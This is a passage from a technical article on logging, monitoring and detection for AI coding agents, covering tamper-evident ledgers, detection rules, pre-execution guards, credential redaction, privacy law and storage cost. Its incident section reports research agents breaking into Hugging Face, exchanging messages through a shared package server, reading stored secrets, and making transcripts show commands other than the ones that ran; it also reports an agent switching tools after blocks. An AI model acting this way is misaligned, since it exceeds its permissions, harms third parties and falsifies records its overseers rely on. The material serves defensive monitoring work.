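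halo-record, a Python package for recording agents, goes further. Anyone can check its chain without a key or an account, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. The newsletter writer arksher, in *Can You Prove Your Log Wasn’t Edited?*, notes that it also gives checkpoints to an outside witness, which exposes a complete rewrite. A checkpoint protects only the events before it. If a laptop sends one every hour, someone could still rewrite the most recent hour.

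A digital signature is another option. IETF's *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft proposal for a common log format, combines SHA-256 chains with optional signatures. Someone without the signing key can't produce a valid signature for a rebuilt chain. But if the key is in the developer's home directory, the agent may be able to use it.

Hash chains take little time to run. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) measured tens of microseconds per event and detected every change in 2,000 randomised trials. A hash chain should catch such changes, so the trials show that the software works as designed, but they provide little evidence of whether an organisation would notice a rebuilt chain.

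*Soei* built its ledger, a chained file, from the 45 sessions of real work. The ledger holds 42,398 events in 15.2 MB, about 20% of the transcripts' 76.1 MB. One laptop core verified the whole chain in about a third of a second, or roughly 126,000 events per second. In its one tampering test, the prototype detected a changed result in the middle of the ledger.

The ledger is small largely because it leaves out the text of prompts, commands and files. It can therefore show that an edit succeeded, but not what the edit changed. *Soei* built the ledger from existing transcripts, some of them months old. If an agent had altered a transcript before then, the ledger would have preserved the altered version. A chain protects events only after they enter it, so a logging program should add each event as it happens.

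### How to find missing records

Sending events off the machine immediately gives an organisation a copy that the developer's account can't easily change. Elastic's security team collects events from Claude Code and Cowork on employees' machines through a central gateway, which authenticates each request and stores the data. The token on each laptop should allow the agent to add records but not to read or delete them. Agentmetry keeps its hash-chained log on the developer's machine, and forwarding is off by default. Until someone turns on forwarding or copies the latest hash elsewhere, the chain can't reveal that the whole log has been rewritten.

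The central copy can contain signs of missing events. Claude Code numbers its events, so a jump from 41 to 43 suggests that one was lost, unless the collector filters some out on purpose. A session that starts at 57 may still be complete, because the `/clear` command creates a new session identifier without restarting the count. Analysts can also look for an approved `tool_decision` with no matching `tool_result`, which could result from a lost event or a crash during the command. Neither check can detect a session that sent no events.

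Claude Code also sends events that describe how a machine is set up:

- `managed_settings_resolved` lists the sources of the managed settings that reached the session. If the administrator turns on `OTEL_LOG_MANAGED_SETTINGS`, it also includes a hash of the final policy, so laptops with the same policy have the same hash.
- `hook_registered` appears once for each configured hook, and can reveal a laptop that lacks the logging hook.
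- `plugin_loaded` lists each enabled plugin and whether it includes hooks.

An entry in this inventory doesn't prove that a hook works, because a plugin still appears in `plugin_loaded` in a session started with `--safe-mode`, even though its hooks don't load. The `hook_execution_complete` event is better evidence because it counts how many hooks succeeded and how many failed. A logging hook that crashes after every tool call would show up in the failure count.

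All these events use the same export as the rest of the telemetry, so a laptop with a broken export sends none of them. The organisation therefore needs another source to list the laptops that use the agent. Device-management software can show which laptops have Claude Code installed, and EDR can show when it started. If EDR recorded Claude Code on 200 laptops last week and the collector received data from 185 of them, the other 15 need checking. EDR may also reveal agents that the telemetry tool doesn't support. For web-based tools, the organisation needs the vendor's records. The vendor's token totals can also help with local agents. If they are much higher than the exported totals, that suggests sessions are missing.

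With `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` on, an analyst can also look for missing sessions by comparing the commit identifiers in Claude Code's events with the repository's history. Suppose 120 commits in a month have Claude Code's Co-Authored-By line and 108 of them match a logged session. The other 12 could come from unlogged sessions, or a developer may have rewritten the commits afterwards, which changes their identifiers. Commits without the line are harder to classify, partly because a person may have committed the agent's edits by hand.

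agentdiff addresses this by storing a signed record for each commit in the repository, with the agent, the model and the lines it wrote. But it also relies on hooks in the agents, so a hook that never runs leaves a gap in its records too. Even a perfect match between commits and sessions covers only work that reached the repository. An agent that read the `.env` file and sent its contents to another server would leave no commit to compare.

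## Can the records catch a harmful action in time?

An agent might read the billing project's `.env` file at 10:14 and send its contents to an outside server eight seconds later. With a good log, an investigator could work out what happened a month later. An alert at 10:20 would be too late to stop the passwords from leaving the laptop, but the security team might still replace them before anyone uses them. Only a check that runs before the tool call that sends the data can prevent the leak.

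| Use of the record | Timing | What the telemetry must provide | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| reconstruction | days to months later | every step, the text, and identifiers that connect the steps | long storage and time to read |
| alert | seconds to hours later | the few fields that a rule searches | fast export and someone who can stop the agent |
| blocking | before the tool call runs | the proposed command or file path | an answer within a second or two |

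A late alert is more useful for some harms than for others. For example, a team can still replace a stolen key, but it can't get back customer data that has already leaked.

### A rule for credential files

A detection rule is a saved search that runs over new events and raises an alert when something matches. Written over events like Beacon's, a rule for credential files could look like this:

```
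name      coding agent reads a credential file
match     event.action = tool.invoked
          tool.name    = Read
          tool.path    ends in  .env  or  .aws/credentials
except    tool.path    contains  /tests/fixtures/
group by  session.id
```

The exception skips a folder of made-up test data. Grouping by session produces one alert even if the agent reads the file ten times.

The rule depends on the file path, so it would never fire with Claude Code's default settings, which omit paths. It also misses `cat .env`, which is a shell command rather than a use of the Read tool. A second condition on the command text would catch that command, but not a script that opens the file itself.

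A rule that searches system-level records can avoid this. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* searches file events from the company's endpoint software for AI tools that access cloud credentials, SSH keys, browser password databases or shell settings. Each search covers the previous nine minutes, so an alert is likely to arrive minutes after a file is read. On Linux, however, the software supplies only file-creation events for this rule, so an agent that reads an existing key does not trigger an alert.

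The rule also needs exceptions. Elastic excludes one file in the Claude app's own folder on Windows, presumably because the app opens it in normal use. The exception applies only to that operating system, program and path. Excluding everything Claude does would produce fewer alerts but make the rule useless.

Rules also have to specify which processes to attribute to the agent. In February, Elastic (2026) published a rule that gives an existing endpoint alert critical severity if the process that triggered it, or that process's direct parent, is a coding assistant. If the agent starts a shell and the shell starts the suspicious program, the agent is the grandparent, and the rule as described wouldn't match.

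Reading `.env` is often harmless, because a billing test may need it to run. A better rule would flag a credential read followed, in the same session, by a connection to an unfamiliar host. This requires a session identifier on both events, but the system-level events that record connections lack one. Harness events usually include the identifier but don't record the connection. Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* lists fields that partly solve this problem. Its `coding_agent.name` field can come from either system calls or hook events, so a team can write rules for both in one language.

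### Why can't teams share their rules?

D'Souza told Help Net Security that a standard for detection rules is still an open problem because there is no normalised schema. The credential rule supports his explanation, since Beacon puts the agent's name in `harness.name`, Sysdig uses `coding_agent.name`, and Elastic's rule matches on the process name. Ordinary security logs have Sigma, a rule format that works across products. D'Souza also has a product to sell, since he wants the standard to be one part of a system that controls agents in real time.

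There is an open format for agent threats. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* describes a project with more than 400 rules, some of which Microsoft and Cisco have built into their own tools. Each rule specifies a text pattern, the field to search (such as the arguments of a tool call), and test cases that the rule must pass.

The project publishes its recall, the share of attacks in a test set that the rules detect, and the results vary enormously:

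| Test set | Recall |
|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks collected from real use | 98.0% |
| hackaprompt | 66.0% |
| garak, all types of attack | 38.5% |
| PromptBench and PromptInject | 0.0% |

Every rule had passed its own test cases. The rules match patterns of characters, so they miss paraphrased attacks. These figures also measure how well the rules detect hostile text, not how well they detect that an agent has opened a credential file. A shared format for rules about agents' actions would still need shared fields for those actions, so D'Souza's complaint is mostly valid.

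### Two hundred false alarms a day

Agents make so many tool calls that even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem. If 1,000 developers each have agents that make 200 calls a day, a rule that wrongly flags 0.1% of those 200,000 calls raises 200 false alerts a day. Checking them at five minutes each takes almost 17 hours, which is full-time work for more than two analysts.

If one call that day is harmful and the rule catches it, the analysts have 201 alerts, of which one matters. Cutting false alerts to two a day would require a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, or one call in 100,000. Grouping alerts by session helps if they cluster. For example, if 200 alerts come from 40 sessions, the analysts have 40 cases to examine.

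Small experiments can't establish rates this low. AgentSpy's security rules raised no false alarms in 50 runs. If the true rate per run is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 50 independent runs is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{50}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 0.058$$

So the true rate of false alerts could be nearly 6% per run, or higher if only runs without harmful behaviour are counted. If 1,000 developers each did ten runs a day, a rate of 5.8% would mean 580 false alerts a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 consecutive runs without a false alert.

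Real endpoint data suggests that false alarms will be common. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined one week of records from customers' Windows machines in June 2026. Counted by machine, 56.2% of the cases where Sophos blocked something an AI agent had started involved access to credentials, and 28.8% involved the way a program was run. Sophos doesn't report total agent activity, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from these figures.

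Many of the credential cases came from a popular add-on that lets an agent control a web browser and decrypts the browser's saved data in the process. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign but still thinks its rule should block it. The rule correctly identified a risky action without any information about intent, so whether the block counts as a false alarm depends on what the rule is for.

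In another case, Cursor tried to write a script to the Windows startup folder, where it would run at every login. Sophos couldn't confirm the script's purpose without its contents. The agent's transcript might have made the purpose clear, which is a good reason to let analysts open the session directly from an alert.

### Checks before the tool call

Blocking an action requires making the same judgement before it runs, in much less time. Grafana's *Set up and monitor coding agents* describes guards, which check each tool call before it runs and block the ones that fail. Guards are off by default. When they are on, the agent waits up to 1,500 milliseconds for an answer, and an administrator can change that limit.

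The administrator also has to choose what happens if the check itself fails:

- **Fail-open:** after an error or timeout, the tool call goes ahead.
- **Fail-closed:** after an error or timeout, the guard blocks the tool call.

Grafana calls fail-open the safer choice for a team that is just starting with guards. It interrupts developers less, but it protects the passwords less too. If 0.1% of the 200,000 daily calls time out, fail-open lets those 200 calls through unchecked, while fail-closed stops them even though they were probably fine. In a full outage, fail-closed stops every agent in the company, while fail-open leaves every agent unguarded. If each call waits for the timeout, fail-open also delays each developer by about five minutes a day.

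Grafana's configuration file has one such setting for all tool calls. A company might prefer to fail closed for deployments and open for everything else, but this setting alone doesn't allow that. The file is also in the developer's home directory, so an agent with shell access could probably turn the guards off for later sessions.

A blocked agent may try another method. In one of Sophos's examples, Codex tried to download Python from its official site. Sophos blocked the first download tool several times, and about ten minutes after the first attempt the agent switched to a second tool, which another rule blocked. The agent was not doing anything malicious, but it behaved as a human intruder would. A guard that forbids one command is therefore weak unless it also covers other ways of doing the same thing. Several blocks in one session justify a separate alert.

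A guard can also use a second model to judge the call, as Codex's automatic reviewer does. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face breach that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from that incident. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI chose runs it already knew were bad. OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless calls the reviewer would also have stopped.

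### Eight days from breach to alert

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, in OpenAI's research environment with some safeguards off. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Because the agents ran on OpenAI's internal systems, OpenAI had records that an ordinary customer wouldn't have.

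OpenAI's report gives the following sequence, in UTC:

| Time | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | agents gain administrator access to an internal package server | none that day |
| 27 June | alert about network scanning | on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | alert after the package server fails | OpenAI takes the server offline and rebuilds it; cyber tests resume on 7 July |
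| 8 July, 00:06 | agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server | none |
| 11 July, 04:38 | a Hugging Face server discloses secrets to an agent | none at OpenAI |
| 11 July, 16:07 | agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers | none at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 12:03 | alert about unusual identity activity | staff begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |

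More than eight days passed between the first disclosed secret and the alert that led OpenAI to the breach. That alert concerned the agents' later activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert, although Hugging Face's investigation might have led to OpenAI anyway.

An alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, had already led responders to discover that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Yet on 5 and 6 July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Better telemetry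 would not have fixed this part of the problem, because the earlier alerts had worked.

Stopping the agents was slow too. The first attempt to stop the runs came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. During that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version of the same model family that was still running.

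OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, it pages people and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. It is also building tools that can halt every run of a given test at once.

All three alerts came from network, availability or identity records rather than the agents' transcripts. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning, but had used it mainly on internal coding work and not on research tests. OpenAI claims that the current version of this system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had already studied the incident when it made the claim, and it gives no false-alarm rate. If the monitor also paged someone 200 times a day,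 its warning might have received the same response as the alert on 27 June.

### What investigators found in the logs

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security telemetry, and a combination of signals exposed the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

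Hugging Face's first attempt at this analysis failed because the commercial models it tried refused to process logs full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. A company that plans to have a model read its incident logs should test beforehand whether the model will accept them. The worst of the intrusion had happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

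Hugging Face could tell from the event log what the attacker had done but not who it was, and on 16 July it still didn't know which model was behind the attack. The answer came from matching details in two separate sets of records. OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage.

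Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, then examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

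The agents' likely motive looked different once their messages and reasoning were available. Hugging Face inferred from about 17,600 recovered actions that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues, who had the messages and reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, subject to the usual doubts about reasoning text as evidence of motive. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

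That belief gave the agents a reason to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had in places managed to make the transcript show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases they saw were small. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that nobody altered the stored logs, since an entry can be misleading from the start. Such an entry would still mislead an investigator. A hash chain wouldn't reveal it, but a separate system-level record of the commands that ran might.

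The investigation had other gaps:

- A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data.
- Many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and the researchers couldn't find out why.
- They had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.
- They first took a name that kept appearing in the messages for a phase of a project. It was the name of an agent, which they learned only on their third visit to OpenAI.

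The work took six days on OpenAI's premises and about $400,000 in API credits, roughly $300 per transcript if all of it was spent on the transcripts. Few companies would spend that much investigating an incident on one laptop, though they would also have far less to read.

The scope was also narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period began on 26 June, but that virtually all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI's response was outside their remit. They therefore did not independently review the 27 June decision not to stop the run, and the main account of that decision comes from OpenAI, which made it.

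OpenAI's reconstruction goes back to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the package server. The company connected its agents to the breach three months later. If it had kept records for only 30 days, as Claude Code does with transcripts by default, it would have lost all records from April and May by 20 July.

### What carries over to laptops and CI?

The frequency of this behaviour probably doesn't carry over to customers' agents, because OpenAI's agents ran without the safeguards that customers get, and some of their tasks may have been impossible. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

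The environment resembled many CI systems, with large numbers of short-lived containers, a shared package server and no person watching each run. The containers also shared one credential for the package server, so in a CI system built this way the server's log wouldn't show which job made each request. Giving each job its own credential is a simple fix. The server's log should also go to the same place as the agents' telemetry, because agents can communicate through a package server and this is easy to overlook.

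Ordinary companies can collect the kinds of network and identity records that triggered OpenAI's alerts. They mostly can't monitor a model's full reasoning, which Claude Code, for example, leaves out of its telemetry. If the reasoning turns out to be the best early warning, customers will depend on vendors to provide it.

On a laptop, there may be only one agent and the developer is often nearby, but the agent can use her credentials. Elastic describes a developer's Mac with Claude Code installed, on which Elastic's software had been raising alerts since 20 July 2026. Most of the alerts were noise, but the serious activity included posting credentials and setting up a program to start automatically. Analysts found this activity by investigating a group of related alerts and a domain with a bad reputation that a process started under the agent had contacted. Using both, they connected scattered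 events into one sequence, which was harder than detecting the individual signals. Elastic sells the software involved, but the case fits the arithmetic above.

A CI job is easier to stop than an agent on a laptop, because the pipeline can cancel the job and revoke its token. To measure its response time in either case, a company can plant a fake credential file in a test repository, have an agent read it, and time how long the alert takes to reach someone and how long that person takes to end the session. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research systems. Fake credentials are also useful outside tests. Hardly any real task requires an agent to read them, so a rule that watches for them should produce few false alarms.

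## What does recording cost in secrets, privacy, storage and speed?

A planted credential can be logged without harm, but real credentials are logged in the same way. If an agent reads the billing project's `.env` file while content capture is on, the company's log will contain every password in the file.

Leaving content capture off also has a drawback, because names and sizes are rarely enough to explain an action. But collecting the text from 1,000 developers puts their source code, credentials and private remarks in one database. An intruder who reached that database could read all of it without breaking into each developer's laptop.

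### Five tokens, 208 copies

*Soei* shows how credentials build up in ordinary transcripts. A program searched the 102,233 records of its 45 Copilot sessions for the formats of GitHub, AWS and Slack tokens, the header lines of private keys, and assignments such as `password = ...`. It found credential-like strings in 1,326 records (1.3%), spread over 16 sessions:

| Where the string was | Records |
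|---|---|
| a person's prompt | 44 |
| an agent's message | 654 |
| the arguments of a tool call | 628 |

People typed very few of these. The agents repeated credentials in their own messages and put them into commands, so one pasted password can end up in dozens of records.

Only 208 of the matches were high-confidence, meaning that they fitted a known token format. They came from 11 sessions and contained five distinct tokens, or about 42 matches per token. Replacing five tokens is quick, but deleting every copy takes longer, especially if a collector has already sent copies to a SIEM and the SIEM has been backed up.

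The other 1,118 matches are weaker evidence, because a line such as `password = "changeme"` in a test would count and *Soei* reports no manual check of how many were real. The search could also have missed some secrets. The three rows of the table account for every match, so none came from tool output, where a printed `.env` file would appear. These transcripts may contain little tool output. All the sessions come from one developer, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different.

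Recording raw model requests multiplies the copies of a secret, because each request repeats the conversation so far. If the agent printed the `.env` file in the first tool call of the failing-test session, the passwords would also be in the next six requests.

A log on the laptop may also be readable by other agents. Beacon keeps its log in the developer's home directory, where any agent running under her account can normally read it. If she keeps two customers' passwords in separate projects, full recording could let an agent working on one project find the other customer's passwords in the log.

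### What do the tools record by default?

Claude Code and Beacon have opposite defaults, according to Anthropic and Help Net Security. Grafana Labs' plugins for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other agents are closer to Claude Code's own export.

| Tool | Recorded by default | Other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | nothing; once export is on, names, sizes and times | a separate setting for each kind of text |
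| Grafana's plugins | model, token use, tool names and timing | `no_tool_content` or `full` |
| Beacon | full telemetry | leave out prompts, raw attributes, command output or diffs; redact chosen fields on the laptop; keep chosen fields in logs that the customer controls |

An administrator who keeps the default settings therefore gets the least sensitive record from Claude Code and the most sensitive one from Beacon. Beacon's default helps after an incident, because nobody can recover text that no program recorded. But a company can also start collecting passwords before anyone has decided who may read them. Anthropic advises customers to turn on tool details only if the collector is approved to hold such content, and getting that approval first seems better.

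Even records described as usage data can contain text. Docker's own agent collects usage telemetry by default, covering command names, token counts and errors. It also records the arguments that follow a command, which Docker warns can contain prompts and file paths. Error events include the text of the error. Claude Code's events expose less, but they can list the folders that a developer selected in the desktop app, and a folder name might reveal a customer that the company hasn't announced.

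### Redaction before storage

Redaction means removing or masking sensitive text. A program can do this on the laptop, in a collector on the way to the database, or in the database afterwards. Redacting earlier leaves fewer copies of the sensitive text.

An allowlist is the most reliable method, because it keeps only what someone has approved. Claude Code uses one when it exports an organisation's managed settings. It keeps true-or-false values, most numbers, and words from a fixed set of options, and replaces every other text value with `[REDACTED]`. A rule that stops agents from reading `.env` becomes `Read([REDACTED])`, so an analyst can tell that a read rule exists but not which file it protects. Because Claude Code masks other text by default, it doesn't need a new pattern for each new kind of password. It does export the names of environment variables, so a variable named after a secret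 project would reveal the project's name.

*Soei* combines three steps before it writes anything to its ledger:

1. It keeps only approved fields for each type of event, which drops prompts, messages, command text and output.
2. It scans the remaining text for credential patterns and replaces each match with a label for its type.
3. It replaces file paths with salted hashes.

A salt is a random value that the program mixes in before hashing. Without it, someone who suspected that a record concerned `invoice.py` could check by hashing that name and comparing the hashes. Anthropic sends its hash of the managed settings only if a customer asks for it, because someone could likewise recover a short policy by hashing guesses.

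*Soei* found no credential patterns in the finished ledger. That is a good result for the first step, but it doesn't show much about how well the scan works, because the first step had already removed most of the dangerous text. A company that wants to keep commands and output has to rely on the scan.

Claude Code leaves redaction of its other telemetry mostly to the customer's collector or database. If tracing is also on, a rule that deletes both copies of the prompt from the log events can still miss a third copy, in the `user_prompt` field of the span for the whole request.

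### Redaction after storage

Someone who finds a password in the database can mask it there, but the collector may have already sent the same event to a second destination. Copies can also expire at different times. According to Grafana Labs, its cloud service applies one retention period to conversations and evaluation results, while metrics and traces follow the policy of the store that holds them. Text that has expired from the conversation store could therefore still be in a trace.

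The text may also have left the company. Grafana lets customers use a language model to score recorded sessions, which sends prompts, messages and tool calls to the model's provider. Masking the stored record later doesn't change what was already sent.

Late redaction also conflicts with a hash chain, because removing a password from a chained event looks like tampering. One solution is to store the text separately and put only its salted hash in the chain. The company can then delete both the text and the salt. The chain stays valid, and without the salt nobody can check guesses at the text against the remaining hash.

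### What does pattern matching miss?

A scanner that looks for known formats does well on tokens and poorly on everything else. With invented examples, a scan like the one in *Soei* would probably give these results:

| Text in the log | Result |
|---|---|
| a GitHub token in its usual format | found |
| `password = "heron42"` | found |
| `password = "changeme"` in a test | found, though it protects nothing |
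| "log in to staging with heron42" | missed |
| the same GitHub token in Base64, a common text encoding | missed |
| a customer's name next to an unpaid invoice | missed |

The fourth row is a particular problem for coding agents because people tell them things in ordinary sentences. The last row shows data that is covered by data-protection law, though it isn't a credential, and a billing project could easily print such data during a test run.

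*Soei* lists detectors for randomness and context as future improvements. A randomness detector flags strings that look too irregular to be words, so it could find a token in an unfamiliar format but would still miss `heron42`. It would also flag git commit identifiers, which are long, random-looking and common in a coding agent's log.

Size limits can interfere with the scan. If Claude Code cuts a field at 60 KB in the middle of a token, a later scan for the complete format won't match the part that remains. Part of a token is usually useless to a thief, but without a match, the scan gives no warning that the agent read the whole token. Redaction should therefore come before truncation where the software allows it.

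Masking secrets completely makes leaks harder to investigate. If a log shows only that an agent sent `[REDACTED]` to an outside server, the security team can't tell which credential to replace. A label such as `[github-token-3]` works better because it hides the value but shows the type and lets an analyst recognise the same token in another session.

### Developers as monitored employees

A log of full prompts may link a developer's name to things she wouldn't put in an email to her manager. She might admit to the agent that she doesn't understand how a rounding function works, blame a colleague for a bug, or ask for help with a letter to her doctor.

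The default metadata is less intimate, but it can still be used to track her workday. Claude Code's events can link her email address to the time of every prompt, and its active time counter separates time at the keyboard from time when the agent is working. From these fields, a manager could see that she sent her first prompt at 9:52 and her last at 23:14, and spent 41 minutes at the keyboard. A colleague who works out the fix on paper before opening the agent would appear idle during that time.

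Security teams have a strong case for collecting at least some of this data. D'Souza argues that without it, they may learn of a problem only after an agent has run commands, installed software or sent data out. He cites malicious packages that steal credentials through coding agents, and hidden instructions that made Copilot Chat expose private code. He sells a solution to this problem, but the incidents in the previous section support his argument.

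The records can also protect developers. If an agent deploys to the wrong cluster, the cluster's log may contain only the developer's credential, but the agent's log can show that she had asked for a change to a unit test.

Most of this benefit doesn't require letting managers browse prompts. Finance can work from token totals by team. Analysts can start from metadata and open the text of a single session when an alert warrants it, with a log of who opened what. D'Souza told Help Net Security that he plans to add redaction controls for fields such as prompts, and limits on which user groups can see the data. Until a product has such limits, the company has to set them in the SIEM or other database that holds the records.

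A dashboard on the developer's own machine needs protection too. Beacon's doesn't accept connections from other computers, but a web page open in the developer's browser runs on the same machine, and *Soei* lists requests from hostile pages to such local services as a known threat. *Soei*'s design requires a secret token for every request, including reads, and checks which site the request came from. Anyone who installs a local dashboard should check whether it does the same.

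### What does the law require?

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers these records because an email address or account identifier makes them personal data. Article 5 requires an employer to collect data for a stated purpose, limit it to what that purpose needs, and keep it no longer than necessary, but sets no number of days. A company that wants to divide the bill between teams would find it hard to justify storing every prompt for a year, since token counters are enough. Detecting stolen credentials is a better reason to keep some text, but using that text later to rate developers would be a different purpose.

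Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states add rules for employment. In Germany, section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the works council, the employees' elected body, a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to systems capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Claude Code's metrics with an email address attached would probably be covered even with all text recording switched off. A company with a works council should therefore reach an agreement with it before turning on the export.

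Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Soei* lists this article among the obligations that a tamper-evident ledger could support. The requirement normally doesn't apply to a general coding agent that fixes billing software, because that isn't among the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. It could apply to an agent built into a high-risk system.

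Annex III includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A product that uses a model to read developers' sessions and score their work could therefore be high-risk, even though the coding agent is not. If so, Article 26 would require an employer using the product to inform the affected workers beforehand and keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

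These duties don't apply yet. An amending law in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### How much storage does it take?

The company from the previous section, with its 1,000 developers, has 200,000 tool calls a day to record. The size of each record makes the difference:

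| Record of one call | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 KB, enough for the main details | 0.4 GB | 146 GB |
| 60 KB, Claude Code's default limit for one text field | 12 GB | 4.4 TB |

Most calls are far smaller than 60 KB. The transcripts in *Soei* average 3.7 KB per tool execution, including the prompts and messages around it. At that rate the company would store about 0.74 GB a day, though transcripts with full command output would be larger. Records like those in the *Soei* ledger would need about 0.15 GB a day.

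Raw model requests grow much faster because of the repetition. Suppose a developer's 200 calls happen in one long session, the agent makes one request per call, and each call adds 2 KB to the conversation. If Claude Code saves the requests untruncated, they add up to:

$$2\times(1+2+\dots+200)=2\times\frac{200\times 201}{2}=40{,}200\ \text{KB}$$

That is about 40 MB a day for one developer and 40 GB for the company, a hundred times the 0.4 GB in the table. Shorter sessions would reduce it a lot, as would condensing long conversations, which the harness normally does.

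At an illustrative price of $5 per GB, the 2 KB records would cost about $730 a year, the 60 KB records $21,900, and the raw requests around $73,000. For most companies, storage cost is a reason to avoid recording raw requests but hardly a reason to leave out the text of commands. The risk of holding that text is a stronger reason to leave it out.

A company can also delete the text sooner than the 2 KB records. Keeping 12 GB of text a day for 14 days and the records for a year takes 168 + 146 = 314 GB, about 7% of what a full year of text would need. Deleting the text early also limits how many old passwords and private remarks a thief could find. However, an investigation that went back three months, as OpenAI's did, would have only the 2 KB records for most of that period.

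Someone has to stop the scheduled deletion of recorded text when an incident starts. At Grafana, a change to the retention period isn't retroactive, so extending it after an alert doesn't restore text that has already expired.

### Labels and sampling

Metrics take up little storage, but labels can multiply the amount. A metrics database stores a separate series of numbers for every combination of label values. Claude Code's token counter distinguishes four types of token and three sources of request, so one developer using one model can produce up to 12 series, and 1,000 such developers can produce up to 12,000.

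Adding a session identifier as another label creates new series for every session. If each developer starts ten sessions a day, the company could gain 120,000 new series a day, or 3.6 million a month, most of which would never receive another value after the session ends. Engineers call this high cardinality. For this reason, Claude Code never attaches the prompt identifier to metrics, and Anthropic provides settings that leave out other labels. The company can still look up the cost of a single session in the log events, where an identifier is just one more field.

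Sampling one session in ten would cut 12 GB a day to 1.2 GB, but would probably lose the one session that leaked a password. Sampling individual events is worse because the log would mostly consist of fragments of sessions. If each event had a one-in-ten chance of being kept, the chance of keeping all six tool results from the failing-test session would be one in a million.

Sampling can instead happen after a session ends. The collector could keep every session with a refused call, a read of a credential file or an unfamiliar host, plus a random tenth of the rest. This suits investigations better, but the collector has to hold the whole session until it ends, and the rules can only select behaviour that somebody expected. Sampling the 2 KB records saves so little that it makes more sense to keep them all.

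### Does recording slow the agent down?

Exporting telemetry in the background should add little delay, because the agent doesn't wait for it. A hook that the agent waits for adds its running time to every call. A logging hook that takes 50 milliseconds and runs before and after each of 200 calls a day adds 20 seconds to the developer's day.

System-level monitoring could slow agents down more, since it adds work to many system calls. *AgentSpy* tested this with nine ordinary tasks and three attack cases, each run ten times with monitoring and ten times without. None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference. The lowest p-value was 0.16, meaning a difference at least that large would occur by chance 16% of the time if monitoring had no effect.

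This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the agents' running times varied widely, with standard deviations from 7% to 85% of the median. In eight comparisons the monitored runs were faster, which monitoring can't have caused. In the data-theft case, the median was 141 seconds with monitoring and 107 without, but with ten runs on each side, this 32% difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers calculate that detecting differences of the size they observed would take between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition. The test therefore rules out a very large slowdown but not a moderate one.

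*AgentSight* reports a small slowdown in each of three tasks with Claude Code:

| Task | Without monitoring | With monitoring | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| exploring a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

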